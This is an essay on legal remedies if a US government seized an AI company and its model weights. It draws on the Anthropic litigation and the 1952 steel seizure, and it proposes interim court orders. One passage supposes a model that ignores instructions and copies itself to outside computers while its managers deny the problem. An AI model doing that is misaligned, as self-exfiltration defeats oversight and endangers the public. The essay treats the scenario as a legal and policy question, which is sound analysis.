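Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By December, Anthropic had won in California and lost in Washington, and its request for rehearing was pending.

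Neither result applies neatly to a seizure. Lin could block the measures with little harm to the military, which remained free to drop Claude, whereas an order returning seized systems would take away something officials said they needed. The D.C. Circuit worried about making the military depend on a supplier it distrusted, but a company that wants its computers back is not asking the military to rely on it.

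### The emergencies a government could claim

The government feared a steel shortage in 1952, but in an AI case its lawyers could argue that the danger came from leaving the model with the company.

Suppose the company's newest model can break into the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and the company is about to sell access to it. This is plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work after briefing senior officials. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A less careful company might release such a model to everyone as soon as a judge returned its systems.

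The government has an even better argument if the danger is theft by a rival state. If a foreign intelligence service is already inside the company's network, returning the weights could let it complete the theft. The company's own argument that a lost secret cannot be recovered would then count against the injunction.

Third, the company may have lost control of a model that is ignoring instructions or copying itself to outside computers, while managers deny the problem. No one in Lin's court disputed that models can depart from their trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Officials who had shut such a model down would not want a court to let the company restart it.

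In each example, as in 1952, the worst harm would fall on people outside the lawsuit. Wrongly blocking the seizure might do far more harm than wrongly allowing it, which might cost one company billions of dollars. A judge could therefore reasonably leave the government in possession even if the disaster was unlikely.

This reasoning works for any claim that is frightening enough, as Justice Frankfurter objected in 1952. A judge should ask how much government possession reduces the danger. For illustration, suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a seizure cuts its probability from 3 percent to 2 percent. The seizure then prevents $10 billion in expected losses. But if keeping a second copy of the weights on government machines raises the probability of an equally costly theft by one percentage point, the benefit disappears. Losing the engineers who know how to contain the model could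 increase the danger further.

A court could also order less drastic measures, such as forbidding a release, having the company disconnect its machines from the internet, or requiring it to admit a government security team. Both supply chain statutes require an official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no evidence that the Department had considered any. Officials can also get a lot by asking. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos and helped secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. The case for a seizure is much stronger against a company that refuses to cooperate.

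Joel Thayer, whose think tank backed the government in the litigation, made a different argument for government control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it would justify a seizure only if no other supplier had an adequate model.

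### What a judge could check

In Lin's court, the government changed its account of the danger within a week. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led many of the negotiations, swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern."

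A technical fact that engineers could verify had ruled out the most alarming claim, but it did not settle the case, because the D.C. Circuit majority still found enough risk in what remained. A judge can determine who has access to a model much more easily than what the model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

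| Claimed emergency | What a judge could check | What would probably rest on classified claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack capability | Test results, release plans and the company's safeguards | Which government systems are vulnerable, and who is ready to attack them |
| Theft by a rival state | Access logs, security practices and signs of an intrusion | How officials know who the intruder is and what it plans |
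| Loss of control | Activity logs, and whether the company can shut the model down | Intelligence about copies running abroad |

Judges can sometimes read classified evidence in private, but then the company cannot point out mistakes in it. One of the supply chain statutes also appears to bar review in any federal court if the government limits disclosure of its decision, although an analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, identified several ways around the bar. A President who seized a company without statutory authority could not rely on that bar.

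Secret evidence might justify a few days of government possession. For anything longer, the judge should insist that someone on the company's side be able to see and answer the evidence. The Department itself gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which makes this more practical.

### What delay costs

METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task these models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time.

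At that rate, a delay of *d* days multiplies the task length by 2^(*d*/110). METR's original estimate, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, gives a more conservative figure.

| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days, from Anthropic's filing to Lin's first injunction | 1.11 times | 1.06 times |
| 55 days, the length of the steel seizure | 1.41 times | 1.20 times |
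| 200 days, from Anthropic's filing to the D.C. Circuit's final ruling | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |

These figures support the government's case on one point. If officials copied the best model on the first day, then after 55 days the copy would handle tasks about 71 percent as long as the newest models could, and after 200 days about 28 percent as long. A copy loses commercial value quickly, so a leak late in the lawsuit would do less damage than one at the start. A late leak might still be dangerous, because an old model that can break into a power station could still do so after better models appear.

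The same figures are bad for an AI company if officials have stopped its research. A steel mill could make the same steel in June 1952 as in April, and its competitors had not developed a better product in the meantime. An AI company would get back a model that was no longer the best in the world. It would have to catch up with rivals that were still improving, and some of its customers would already have switched. If officials let training continue, the company would lose less ground.

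The numbers are rough. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper estimate for one model was 2.3 times the central one, a wider gap than 55 days of progress would produce. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, adds that the measure covers only coding, which AI companies concentrate on. A model that can do tasks 41 percent longer is also not necessarily worth 41 percent more.

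Even so, a judge should be wary of refusing an injunction on the ground that a final ruling will come soon. The D.C. Circuit put Anthropic's case on a fast schedule and still took 200 days, or nearly two doublings, before any rehearing. The government could reply that delay hurts it too, since a rival state makes the same progress while an injunction keeps American officials away from the model. That reply is fair only if officials seized the model to use it, rather than to stop a release.

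### Ruling on a statute

In 1952 the government argued that the courts could avoid the constitutional question by refusing the injunction. A modern President who seized an AI company's property would probably cite a statute, which would give a court another way to avoid the question. The court could order the property returned on the ground that the statute does not allow the seizure, without deciding what a President may do in an emergency when Congress has been silent.

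Lin avoided only some of the constitutional questions. In March she declined to decide whether Trump had the power to issue his order, because Anthropic was likely to win on other grounds. In August she held that Hegseth's designation violated the statute he had invoked. But she also decided the free speech and due process claims, and addressed them first. Trump's order cited no statute, so she could not decide its legality through statutory interpretation alone.

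Anthropic also brought a claim under *Youngstown* but lost it. Lin thought its passing references to several contracting statutes and Congress's control of spending did not show that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. A seized company should do better, because a President has a much stronger case for choosing the government's software than for taking over someone else's computers. The company would still be wise to argue the point as thoroughly as the steel companies did.

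Avoidance of this kind helps owners more than the government. A court that finds a statutory violation can often stop there, but if it finds the statute satisfied, it must decide any constitutional objections. The D.C. Circuit majority had to decide such objections in September, and it rejected the due process claim because the Department had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair chance to respond.

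If a President cited no statute at all, the government would be left with its 1952 request.

### Interim orders for a seized AI company

An order modeled on the Supreme Court's wage freeze of 3 May 1952 could let officials hold an AI company's offices and computers, guard its model's weights and block a release. Unless the company agreed, the officials could not copy or transfer the weights, change the staff's pay or duties, or use the model themselves.

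The 1952 order was easy to police because every steelworker would have noticed a change in wages. A ban on copying is much harder to enforce because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The court could limit the speed of the company's connection to ten megabits per second, so that a ten-terabyte file would take about 93 days to send, or 46 if officials compressed it to half its size. But a large company could hardly serve its customers at that speed, and the limit would not stop anyone from walking out with a hard drive, so guards from both sides would have to watch the machines.

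The court could also order encryption that needs two keys, one held by the company and one by the government. This would build the 1952 consent requirement into the machines. It would work only for stored weights, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model.

A ban on transfers would reach beyond the officials named in the lawsuit. Lin pointed out in March that White House staff could not act in concert with the agencies she had enjoined, even though she had not enjoined the White House. A contractor who knowingly accepted the weights would also risk punishment for contempt. The court could require a sworn weekly list of everyone with access. These measures would deter officials and contractors more than spies, and a judge might learn of a breach only when it was too late to reverse it.

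The order's terms on staff would be the easiest to enforce, because researchers would know at once if officials changed their pay or assignments. Although the order could not make researchers stay, it should also stop the agency and its contractors from recruiting them during the lawsuit, since the government may owe the company nothing for a team it hires away.

Limits on how officials use the model would be the hardest to enforce. Someone collecting answers to train another model can look like an ordinary user. Anthropic cannot see what the Department asks Claude on the Department's own systems and has no technical means of enforcing its terms there. A seized company would probably have the same problem, so the court would need a neutral expert with a security clearance to inspect the logs.

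A simpler order would forbid all use of the model for a short time, except for tests needed to contain an immediate danger. If the government seized the company to prevent a cyberattack, a theft or a loss of control, the order should barely hinder it, because guarding the model or switching it off would serve that purpose. If officials insist they need to *use* the model, they are claiming a military need like Truman's need for steel, and the judge should ask for evidence of it.

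The order should also expire after about three weeks unless the government justifies an extension. Lin heard both sides and wrote a 43-page opinion within 17 days of Anthropic's filing, so a court can realistically replace an emergency order with a considered one in three weeks.
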